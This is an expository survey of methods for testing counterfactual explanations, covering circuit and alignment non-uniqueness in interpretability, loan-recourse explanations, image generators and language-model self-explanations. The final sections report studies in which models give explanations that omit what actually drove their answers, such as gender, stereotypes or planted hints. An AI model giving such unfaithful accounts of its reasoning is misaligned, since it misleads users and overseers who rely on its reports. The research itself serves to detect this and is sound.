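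Interchange interventions separated the rival hypotheses in the two-pathway network but not here. One reason is that IIA scores each hypothesis only on the swaps that hypothesis defines. An algorithm with a variable for "a or b" is scored on swaps of that variable, but those swaps aren't defined for an algorithm without it. Both algorithms can therefore score 100% on different sets of swaps.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers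 alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts exaggerate how much the explanations differ. The circuit search counted every subnetwork that worked, so a circuit with one idle connection added counted as a new circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reserves the term "strong" non-uniqueness for a model with two faithful circuits that share few edges.

Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a large language model, so the counts may not carry over. But the problem occurs in published research. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two studies, by Chughtai and colleagues and by Stander and colleagues, that explained how networks solve the same algorithmic task. Both explanations looked valid, but the mechanisms they proposed were inconsistent with each other.

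### Maps flexible enough to fit almost anything

Distributed alignment search uses rotations, which are linear, so each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the search may use any reversible function instead, then under certain conditions any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it.

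The key condition is that every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart. A sufficiently flexible map can then work out the input from the activations and compute the algorithm's variables itself. After a swap, it can produce whatever activations make the later layers give the required answer, so the map performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

The same thing happened in experiments, even with networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models on identifying who receives something. Their non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights. On a 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

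Findings about where a network does something can also disappear when the maps are flexible. One small network compared the values within each of two pairs and output whether both pairs matched or both differed. With linear maps, the results of the two comparisons were much harder to find in the third layer than in earlier layers, but this difference disappeared with non-linear maps.

The proof shows that a perfect map exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names absent from its training data, its IIA was low. Their maps also failed to align one algorithm with the small network, scoring only about 50%, apparently because they weren't flexible enough.

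An IIA score therefore means little unless the researcher restricts the maps and can justify the restriction. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, with linear maps as a reasonable choice when there is evidence that the network stores the relevant features linearly. In the Pythia experiment, the linear maps' accuracy rose as the model learned the task, which makes them look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues concede that they can't formally justify this intuition. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, a sign that the map had learned part of the task. Without a good reason for a particular restriction, it is better to report the scores for several levels of map flexibility than only the highest score.

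### Feature dictionaries of different sizes

Some counterfactual claims are about a feature, such as "Had the Einstein feature been inactive, the model would not have mentioned relativity." Researchers often get such features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of directions and describes each activation as a sum of a few of those directions. Some hoped that a large enough dictionary would list a model's true features.

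*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries for one layer of GPT-2 Small. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts there had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Adding unmatched entries to the smallest dictionary usually improved its description of the activations, so that dictionary had been missing information.

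Larger dictionaries also merge features. A dictionary could describe three colours and three shapes with six entries, two of which would be active for a blue square. With nine entries, one for each combination, only one would be active. Training rewards having few active entries, so it favours the combinations. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the entries of a large dictionary, which split the "Einstein" entry into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. The second autoencoder accounted for only about 55% of the variation among the entries.

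A claim that begins "Had the Einstein feature been inactive" describes a definite edit only if it specifies the dictionary. With a smaller dictionary, the nearest edit might switch off everything related to science or Germany. Leask and colleagues suggest trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Repeating the edit with a second dictionary would show how much the counterfactual answer depends on that choice.

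### Checks that can rule out rivals

**Randomised networks.** *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with randomly weighted copies of the network into a p-value:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks).

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

Comparing a trained model with random versions of it can overturn a result that looks strong. In one experiment, simple classifiers used the activations of BERT, an early language model, to predict whether film reviews were positive. They did far better than guessing at every layer, but not significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on 100 random versions of BERT. When the classifiers predicted parts of speech instead, only those using the middle layers did better than the ones trained on random versions. Random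 layers still pass on information about which words a text contains, which a classifier can use even though the model's training contributed nothing to it.

Randomising everything except the trained word embeddings (the numbers that represent each word at the input) shows how much of a result comes from the embeddings. Randomising one block of layers shows whether the result depends on that block's trained weights. But none of these baselines could distinguish circuit A from circuit B in the two-pathway network, since both compute the output.

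**Hypothesis tests for circuits.** Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, test a circuit against three ideals:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other on a random example.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the full model's performance.
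- Minimality: every edge matters more than edges on irrelevant paths added at random.

Two circuits that researchers built into models by hand passed all three tests. The other four came from trained transformers. The circuit for repeating earlier text passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing code documentation passed only minimality. The remaining two, including the GPT-2 Small circuit for identifying who receives something, passed none. All four were still much better than random subnetworks.

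These tests assume that the ideal holds and look for evidence against it, so a small sample makes a circuit more likely to pass. A circuit can also fail because of the network's structure rather than a mistake in choosing the circuit. In the two-pathway network, no circuit can meet all three ideals. Removing only A leaves B to produce the output, and vice versa, while the circuit with both nodes contains one it doesn't need.

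Shi and colleagues also compare circuits with random ones, and later work adds comparisons with other tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) proposes removing a task's own circuit and then, separately, the circuits for other tasks. If the damage is about the same, the circuit isn't specific to its task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, random circuits of the same size scored at most 0.004 on subject-verb agreement. The agreement circuit scored zero on the paper's other task, while that task's own circuit scored above 0.9 on it in four of the five models. These results are good evidence that the circuits do something specific, but the circuits aren't unique, because repeating the search gave a different one in all five models.

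Testing an explanation on new prompts is useful, but testing it on new kinds of intervention can be more informative. The best interventions are those for which the surviving explanations imply different outputs, such as setting A to 1. The inputs should also differ in substance from those used to fit the explanation. Sutter and colleagues' maps did well on held-out sentences containing familiar names, but not on sentences containing new ones.

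If several explanations pass the tests, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them. For the two-pathway network before any single-node tests, the correct report is that either pathway suffices and that the data don't show whether the network uses one, the other, or both.

Researchers can use other criteria to narrow the set of explanations, if they state those criteria. Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour explanations that are simple, predict new data, and are hard to adjust after a failed prediction. These preferences are sensible, but they can't be used to choose between A and B. Simplicity also didn't single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments.

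Sometimes it is enough to know that two models work the same way, without knowing how they work. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) make variants of each model by changing components that don't affect the behaviour. They then check whether a model's internal representations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. If not, they count the two models as equivalent.

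One study measured agreement between 600 transformers built to detect whether ten numbers were a permutation of 1 to 10. Each transformer used one of six known methods. Models that shared a method had high agreement scores. The average score was 0.43 between models that used different sorting methods, but only 0.01 between models that sorted and models that counted. A high score could justify studying a small model in place of a large one, but it would not show which of several explanations is right for either model.

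### Is a unique mechanism necessary?

Realists think a network implements one particular algorithm and that interpretability should find it. Pragmatists ask only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour and help people control it. Méloux and colleagues mention a precedent for the pragmatist view in classical mechanics, where physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

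In 2025, Nanda and others proposed judging interpretability by its success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task supports conclusions about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail afterwards. They accept that different uses need different amounts of certainty. Steering a concept may require finding only the group of directions that carries it, while editing one piece of knowledge may require finding the individual components.

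The two-pathway network suggests that uniqueness matters when the surviving explanations predict different results for something you plan to do. An engineer who wants to monitor the output can read node A and will be right on every normal input, whether or not A is the only mechanism. But an engineer who thinks circuit A alone produces the output, and disables A to stop the network from outputting 1, will fail even by the pragmatist's own standard, because B takes over.

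Two explanations may predict the same result for every intervention tried so far but different results for the next one, which is a problem for pragmatists. Realists believe that one true algorithm exists, but this belief doesn't help anyone recognise it. Both pragmatists and realists need to know which rival explanations their evidence has ruled out.

### Counterfactual claims that survive

A claim about a specific activation doesn't depend on choosing an explanation. When X is 1 in the two-pathway network, "Had A been 0, Y would still have been 1" is true, and so is "Had A and B both been 0, Y would have been 0." Anyone can confirm both by running the network, whatever they think the circuit is. Similarly, the claim that one circuit is sufficient, under a stated way of removing everything else, remains true if other sufficient circuits are found.

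Some claims about an algorithm's variables also hold, but only relative to that algorithm, because a rival algorithm may not have the same variables. For example, in the XOR algorithm "a or b, but not both", if the "a or b" variable were 0, the output would be 0. Every alignment with an IIA of 100% gives this answer, so the claim holds even if nobody can tell which alignment is right.

If several explanations pass the tests, the tests don't justify claiming that a circuit is the only mechanism or that a step happens in only one place. They also don't justify a prediction on which those explanations disagree. If the model is frozen, the next experiment to run is one that tests that prediction. If nobody can run it yet, for example because it concerns a kind of jailbreak that doesn't exist, the honest answer is the full range of outputs that the remaining explanations allow.

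## Testing counterfactual explanations of individual decisions

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed a model's decision. For example, an applicant who was refused a loan might be told, "If your income had been 40, you would have got the loan," which is more useful to them than a list of circuits. Anyone with access to the model can check this claim by changing the income to 40, keeping the other inputs the same, and looking at the output.

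That sentence can be read as two different claims, though. It can mean that the model would have approved the loan if it had received the same form with 40 in the income box. It can also mean that the applicant would have got the loan if they had earned 40. This second claim depends on facts outside the model, because earning more might also have changed the applicant's savings.

Suppose the lender approves an application when 2 × income + savings is at least 100. The applicant has an income of 30 and savings of 20, which gives a score of 80. If only income changes, it must rise by 10 to reach the threshold, since 2 × 40 + 20 = 100. But if each extra unit of income would also have added half a unit of savings, an increase of 8 would have been enough, since savings would have risen to 24 and 2 × 38 + 24 = 100.

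### Searching for the smallest change

The best-known method comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Given an input x, a model f and a desired output y′, it looks for the changed input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalizes missing the desired output, and d is the distance between the original and changed inputs. The program solves for x′ repeatedly, raising λ until the output is close enough to the target. It also starts from several random points, because a complicated model can have many local solutions.

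In the loan example, let the target be 100 and let the distance be the sum of the changes. With λ = 0.1, the best edit raises income by 8.75, which brings the score to 97.5. With λ = 1, it raises income by 9.875, which brings the score to 99.75.

### Does the change flip the output?

Neither of those edits would get the applicant the loan, because both scores are below 100. The first test is therefore to round each edited value to one that the form accepts, then run the deployed model on the edited form. The share of explanations that pass is called their validity.

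Most methods pass this test on tabular data. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) benchmarked 14 methods on 18 datasets, and most of those that explain single decisions had perfect validity. But *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) tested ROAR-LIME, a method that optimises against a simple approximation of the model, and found that only 73% of its explanations flipped the real model's output on a wine-quality dataset. *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026) reports validity of 36% and 23% for two earlier methods on one time-series dataset.

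If a model samples its output, a change in a single output may be due to chance. Beckers suggests asking instead whether the changed input makes a very different output sufficiently probable.

### Is the changed input realistic?

Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average (GPA), their entrance exam score and their race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. They then searched for changes that would bring each prediction to the average. Some results had a race value of 0.3 or −1.0. When they allowed only 0 and 1, the search returned a GPA of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another.

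Limits on each value would exclude those answers, but not an unrealistic combination of ordinary values, such as a 19-year-old with 15 years of work experience. Researchers have several measures for this:

- Furman and colleagues estimate how common similar inputs are in the data.
- *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) uses a network that learns to restore corrupted inputs, and treats a large restoration error as a sign of an unusual input.
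- *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) takes the average distance to training examples that have the desired outcome. This can be misleading if those examples form two clusters, because a point in the empty gap between them may score as well as a point inside one.

Making a counterfactual closer to the original input often makes it less realistic. Furman and colleagues found that the methods that gave the closest counterfactuals, including Wachter and colleagues' method, could produce inputs unlike most of the data.

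A realistic form may also be out of the applicant's reach. A higher credit score, for example, is realistic because many people have one, but applicants can't set their own scores directly.

### Is it close under a defensible distance?

Different distance measures can give different explanations. If the lender measures distance by adding up the sizes of the changes, the closest approved form has income 10 higher. With straight-line distance, it has income 8 higher and savings 4 higher.

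Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical gap between a person's value and the median, and adding up the results. If the MAD is 5 for income and 20 for savings, raising income by 10 counts as 2 and raising savings by 20 counts as 1, so the closest explanation now involves only savings.

The choice of distance also changed the counterfactual in the law school example. For a student with a GPA of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, plain squared distance gave a counterfactual with a GPA of 1.5 and a score of 38.4. The MAD-weighted distance kept the GPA at 3.1 and lowered the exam score to 34.

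A MAD measures how much people differ on a feature, not how hard it is for one person to change it. Ages vary widely, but an applicant can't become younger. If the explanation is meant as advice, the distance should reflect the effort each change would take, and the lender should choose the distance before seeing which explanations it produces.

### Do different methods agree?

No method was best on every measure in Furman and colleagues' benchmark. Among methods for single decisions, CADEX gave the explanations closest to the original inputs, DiCE changed the fewest features, and PPCEF and CCHVAE produced realistic inputs with near-perfect validity.

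Two counterfactual explanations can differ and both be true. The applicant would have got the loan if the form had shown 10 more in income, and also if it had instead shown 20 more in savings. Disagreement between methods means only that neither explanation should be presented as the sole reason for the refusal.

It also lets a lender choose a convenient explanation. In Wachter and colleagues' example with MAD-weighted distance, the explanations for both black students changed their race to white, which is evidence that the predictions depended on race. The explanations for the white students left race unchanged, but that isn't evidence that race was irrelevant to their predictions. Reporting only changes to exam scores could conceal a dependence on race. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several diverse explanations. An auditor can also test for this dependence directly by changing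 only race.

### Does it survive retraining?

Suppose the lender retrains its model and the threshold rises to 105. The form with income 40 and savings 20 still scores 100, as does the one with income 38 and savings 24, so the new model rejects both. The original explanation is still true of the model that made the decision, but it is no longer good advice. (If extra income does add to savings, an applicant who really earned 10 more would have savings of 25 and a score of exactly 105. The advice based on the form would then work, but only by luck.)

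Kostrzewa and Zięba measured how often this kind of failure happens. They generated explanations for small neural networks on four datasets and tested them on 200 altered versions of each network. They used eight kinds of alteration, such as training from a new random seed, training on resampled data, and making small random changes to the weights.

Explanations from Wachter and colleagues' method failed 32% to 48% of the time, depending on the dataset. On a breast cancer dataset, half of them failed when only the random seed changed. On average across the datasets, new seeds changed less than 5% of predictions on ordinary test cases. The explanations failed much more often than these predictions changed because the method's search stops as soon as it reaches the decision boundary, where a small shift can reverse the output.

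The table gives results for some of the methods on the breast cancer data and on HELOC, a dataset of applications for home-equity credit. Distance is the average change per feature, scaled by the MAD.

| Method | Survived, breast cancer | Survived, HELOC | Distance, HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 68% | 52% | 0.44 |
| APΔS | 59% | 95% | 0.36 |
| Nearest training example with the desired outcome | 95% | 83% | 0.86 |
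| BetaRCE | 97% | 98% | 0.92 |
| RobX, balanced setting | 99.9% | 100% | 0.96 |
| RobX, strict setting | 100% | 100% | 1.37 |

The most reliable methods require larger changes from people. In the loan example, advice to earn 13 more instead of 10 would still work under the new threshold, but some applicants would raise their income more than the lender turned out to require.

A guarantee against one kind of change to a model may be no help against another. APΔS has a probabilistic guarantee for small changes to the weights, and on the breast cancer data 94% of its explanations survived such changes. Only 11% survived retraining with a new seed, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

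Survival rates can also mislead because they leave out explanations that were invalid before the change. On the wine data, 93% of ROAR-LIME's valid explanations survived, but only 73% of its explanations were valid to begin with, so 68% of requests led to an explanation that worked both before and after the change.

This benchmark covers only numerical tables and small networks. A lender can get more relevant figures by retraining its own model several times in the usual way and testing old explanations on the new versions. It should also allow for people who nearly follow the advice, since an applicant who raises income by 9.5 instead of 10 would fail even under the old threshold. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists robustness to such small deviations as a separate kind of robustness.

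### Equally accurate models

Many models may fit the same data about equally well, and the lender's choice among them may be arbitrary. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of this problem, reports that counterfactual explanations from one model often fail on the others.

Suppose a second model is just as accurate but approves applicants when income + 2 × savings is at least 102. The form with income 40 and savings 20 scores only 80. The smallest change that satisfies both models is 6 more income and 8 more savings, a total of 14. An applicant who can manage a total change of only 12 could satisfy the first model with 10 more income or the second with 11 more savings, but could not satisfy both.

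Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, look for changes that work for every model whose training loss is within ε of the best. For a linear model with weights θ, they approximate this set by an ellipsoid. The lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives to a changed input x′ is

θᵀx′ − √(2ε x′ᵀH⁻¹x′),

where H describes how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from θ. If this score is above the threshold, all the models in the ellipsoid approve. For neural networks, the method varies only the last layer, so a network with different earlier layers may still reject the applicant.

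*Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) allows a mixture of models, such as neural networks and decision trees. Its algorithm proposes a change, gives more weight to the models on which that change scores worst, and repeats. Requiring a favorable decision from more diverse models could greatly reduce the success rate for a given budget, and sometimes no change works for all of them.

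An older and simpler option is to choose counterfactuals close to real examples. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, found that explanations supported by data transferred better between models than those that made the smallest change, but required larger changes under any one model.

### What would have happened if the applicant had acted differently

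None of these tests can show what would have happened if the applicant had actually earned more. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) addresses this with causal recourse, which looks for the set of actions that takes the least effort instead of the nearest approved form. It treats each action as an intervention in an SCM of the applicant's circumstances and uses the three-step evaluation to compute the resulting form.

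When background factors simply add to each equation, a feature that the applicant doesn't act on becomes

new value = old value + f(new causes) − f(old causes).

With 8 more income, savings become 20 + 0.5 × 38 − 0.5 × 30 = 24, which gives the score of 100.

The calculation requires much more knowledge than running the model does. Whoever does it has to know which features affect which, by how much, and that there are no hidden confounders. They also need to know which features the applicant can change and how hard each change would be. The type of action matters too. For example, a person who borrows money from relatives may keep saving part of their salary, so the loan adds to their savings, which still depend on their income.

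Ignoring these effects can make advice too demanding, as in the loan example, or make it fail. Suppose the better-paid job is in an expensive city, so each extra unit of income reduces savings by half a unit. An applicant who earns 10 more would have savings of 15 and a score of 95, which is too low. They would need to earn about 13.3 more, rather than 10.

Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on an explanation is in general guaranteed to produce the edited form only if the changed features don't affect any other feature. In the loan example, the advice to save 20 more meets this condition as long as savings don't affect income, but the advice to earn 10 more doesn't meet it.

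They also compared the two approaches on German credit data. For one 32-year-old man, the nearest explanation amounted to waiting six years. Causal recourse recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. Among 50 rejected people, actions based on explanations required on average 39% more effort than causal recourse under one model and 65% more under another. These figures depend on how the researchers measured effort and on linear equations fitted to the data, so they don't show that the recommended actions would have worked for real borrowers.

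Wachter and colleagues left out causal models, arguing that accurate ones are hard to build and to explain to the public. They also note that people can use explanations to find errors in their data. For that purpose, it is right to edit only the form. If a clerk entered an applicant's income as 30 instead of 40, correcting the entry doesn't change the applicant's savings.

### When nobody knows the equations

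Lenders rarely know how an applicant's savings would respond to a higher income. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen et al., 2020) shows that without this knowledge, no amount or type of data can, in general, guarantee that an action would have worked. The obstacle is the same as in the medical example, where two models fitted every experiment but disagreed about the patient who died. The exception is again an action that changes only features that don't affect any others.

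A weaker claim is still possible if the causal graph is known and there are no hidden confounders. Ordinary data then determine the average result of an action among people who share the features the action doesn't affect. A lender could state that 90% of similar applicants would get the loan if they earned 10 more, without promising that any particular applicant would.

Another option is to average over many plausible equations and recommend an action only if its expected score is above the threshold by a safety margin. In a simulated loan system with seven variables and a simple linear classifier, this worked for every applicant. Advice based on a single fitted set of equations worked for 19% or 41% of applicants, depending on the type of equation. The safer actions took about 14% more effort than the best actions under the true equations. With a random forest as the classifier, the single-equation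 methods worked for 94% and 92% of applicants, so how much a wrong equation matters depends on the classifier.

The safer method assumed that background factors enter each equation as added terms and follow a bell curve, which no experiment can confirm. When the researchers simulated a system that broke this assumption, the method's success rate was 95%, while a version of the group-average method reached 100%.

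The right method also depends on what the background factors represent. If they are mostly lasting traits of the applicant, such as thrift, it makes sense to hold them fixed. If they include economic conditions that may change before the next application, the group average predicts the outcome better.

### Generated images

For an image classifier, searching for the smallest change that flips the output usually produces an adversarial example, in which the changes are too faint for a person to notice. Wachter and colleagues attribute this to the changed image lying slightly outside the space of real images. The image passes a test of whether the output flips, but it doesn't show a doctor how a scan would have looked if the patient had been older.

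Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*, survey generators that can attempt this. Such a generator uses the three-step evaluation to produce a new image in which a labelled attribute, such as age, is different. Nobody has a photograph of the alternative world to compare it with, so researchers test whether the generator behaves consistently. For a brain scan of a 60-year-old, the tests are:

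- **Composition:** set the age to 60, its actual value. The image should not change. Any difference is detail that the generator lost or invented, and repeating the step shows whether the errors build up.
- **Reversibility:** change the age to 80 and then back to 60. The result should match the original scan.
- **Effectiveness:** change the age to 80 and have a separate model estimate the age from the new image. The estimate should be close to 80, and attributes that age doesn't affect should stay the same.

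A generator needs all three tests because each is easy to pass alone. For example, a generator that always returns the original image has perfect composition and reversibility but no effectiveness, while returning the same scan of an 80-year-old for every patient is effective but fails the other two tests.

The effectiveness score also depends on the model that estimates age. If a hospital scanned most of its older patients on a different machine, the generator could reproduce that machine's image quality, and an age estimator trained on the same data might estimate a higher age because of it. Testing with an estimator trained on scans from a single machine would help expose this.

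Any SCM without loops meets all three conditions exactly, even if its functions are wrong. Two generators could therefore pass every test and still disagree about how this patient's brain would have looked at 80. Follow-up scans of the same patient can show whether a prediction of ageing was roughly right, but no such check exists for a change that never happens, such as the patient having been born a different sex.

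## Testing what a language model says would have changed its answer

When a language model explains its answer, the explanation usually implies a counterfactual. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, and it chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. Its explanations cited skills, traits and age, but never gender, which implies that it would still have favoured the younger candidate if the two had swapped genders. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, GPT-3.5 chose the younger candidate, now a man, only 30% of the time.

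An explanation is called faithful if it correctly describes what influenced the answer. Researchers can test this without looking inside the model by treating the stated reason as a prediction of how the model would respond to a different input.

### Turning an explanation into a prediction

A full test has six steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer and explanation.
2. Write altered versions of the question before seeing how the model answers them.
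3. Show a predictor (a person or another model) the original question, answer and explanation, and ask how the model would answer each altered version.
4. Collect predictions for the same versions from a predictor who sees the question and answer but no explanation.
5. Run each altered question in a new conversation, so that the first answer can't influence it. If the model samples its words, run every version several times.
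6. Compare both sets of predictions with the model's actual answers.

The fourth step matters because many small edits leave the answer unchanged, so someone who always predicts "same answer" can look well informed.

Chen and colleagues applied this idea to language models in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) and called it counterfactual simulatability. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers that dolphins swim because "all aquatic animals swim". A reader would then expect the model to answer that starfish swim. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader, even though the answer about dolphins was right. Chen and colleagues excluded questions that can't be answered from the explanation.

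The altered question also has to stay close to the original. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, discuss a model that judges a hummingbird heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. Asking it whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill mostly tests its beliefs about dollar bills.

To avoid this, they took pairs of real cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease and staff turnover, that differed in at most two features. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs and measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

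gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 36.5%, so every model's explanations helped on average. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictor models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women. It explained that it would not take active measures, but it swerved when the genders were reversed.

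Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. The other model's explanation therefore provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, so a positive gain is weak evidence that a model's explanation contains information available only to that model.

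### Hints that explanations leave out

In the best-known tests, researchers add a cue to the prompt. If a model answers A to an exam question but B after they add "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", the cue probably changed the answer. A faithful explanation of the second answer should mention the professor.

Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to this problem in 2023. In one of their tasks, models answered deliberately ambiguous questions about two people from different social groups, with a weak piece of evidence about each person. The models sometimes chose according to a stereotype and then cited the weak evidence as their reason, which hid the bias.

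The evidence is mixed on whether the long working that reasoning models write reveals more than ordinary models' explanations. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), a 2025 study found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but it tested only hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged some types of hint as little as 25% of the time. A follow-up on 12 open-weight models found that the working and the final answer acknowledged hints at different rates, so researchers should report which of the two they read.

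*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) tested whether a second model could tell from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning if a cue had changed its answer. It measured how often the second model missed a cue that had changed the answer and how often it wrongly identified one that hadn't. On logic problems, the second model caught only 12% of the cases where a cue had changed the answer. Including cues that made no difference is equally important, since a model that said every cue had changed the answer would never miss one.

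Hint tests show only whether a model reports one influence that the researcher already knew about, so a model that passes may still leave out influences that nobody planted. The tests also produce fewer usable cases as models get better at ignoring hints.

### Counterfactuals that the model writes itself

A researcher can ask a model for a prediction directly instead of deriving one from an explanation. For example, the researcher might ask, "What is the smallest change to this patient's record that would have made you predict low risk?" Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar studied such requests in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) and, according to Beckers, concluded that models still did rather poorly.

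Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, checked whether the change a model proposed was the smallest that would flip its decision. They used records with two to four features and got each model's prediction for every possible combination of feature values, between 1,600 and 1,936 per dataset. They could then find the closest record that would have flipped each decision.

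When the researchers asked for any change that would flip the decision, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but the changes were much larger than necessary. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 gave the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. That house had 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The answer is correct, but a seller would learn almost nothing from it about the smallest change that would flip the model's decision.

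When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. On the income data, the share of edits that flipped the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and datasets, only 15% of answers matched a smallest change exactly.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at writing edits that changed their own decisions, whereas the earlier study had found no clear link with general ability. It also found that prompting the model with a guiding rationale produced smaller edits that looked more like human reasoning but changed the model's decision less often. Judging these explanations by how sensible they looked would therefore have favored the ones that failed more often.

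### Comparing concepts with stated reasons

Matton and colleagues extended the nurse test to every concept in a question. They estimated how much the model's answers shifted when another model, GPT-4o, changed or removed each concept, and how often the model's explanations implied that the concept mattered. They defined faithfulness as the correlation between these two numbers, so a score of 1 means that the explanations emphasise the concepts in proportion to their real effects.

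| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

Each score comes from 30 questions, and the uncertainty ranges overlap too much to rank the models. The individual patterns are more informative. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined, giving the question's ambiguity as the reason. Removing the descriptions of the men's wealth left the question just as ambiguous, but GPT-4o then frequently picked the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had apparently made GPT-4o more cautious, but its explanations omitted this influence.

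A medical example is harder to interpret. Claude's explanations never mentioned a collapsed cheerleader's mental status on arrival, although removing it had the largest effect of any concept. But the sentence that describes her as alert also says she is anorexic, and the published scores don't show whether GPT-4o removed both facts. If it did, the diagnosis itself would have become less clear, and the effect would be little evidence that her mental status mattered.

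### When an edit changes more than one thing

Unintended edits are the main threat to every test that rewrites text. A model told to change one concept will often also correct the spelling, adjust the tone or alter the length. If the answer then changes, any of these edits could be the cause.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem on a reward model, which scores answers during the training of other models. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to make each review begin with a consonant and change nothing else. In one review, GPT-4o also fixed the typos, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, a change that could be mistaken for the effect of the new first letter.

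Their remedy is to rewrite the text twice and compare the two rewrites. They had GPT-4o turn the new version back into one that began with a vowel, and this second rewrite also scored −5.6. The measured effect is then zero, because both rewrites have clean spelling. The method works if the unwanted changes are the same in both directions and affect the score independently of the concept under study. It would fail if, for example, GPT-4o made reviews longer whenever it made them more positive.

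Another control is a placebo edit. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) examines systems that rewrite retrieved documents before a model reads them. To test whether a rewritten passage helps because it contains the answer, the study masks the answer in one copy and a random stretch of equal length in another. Subtracting the effect of the random mask from the effect of the answer mask removes the damage that any mask would do.

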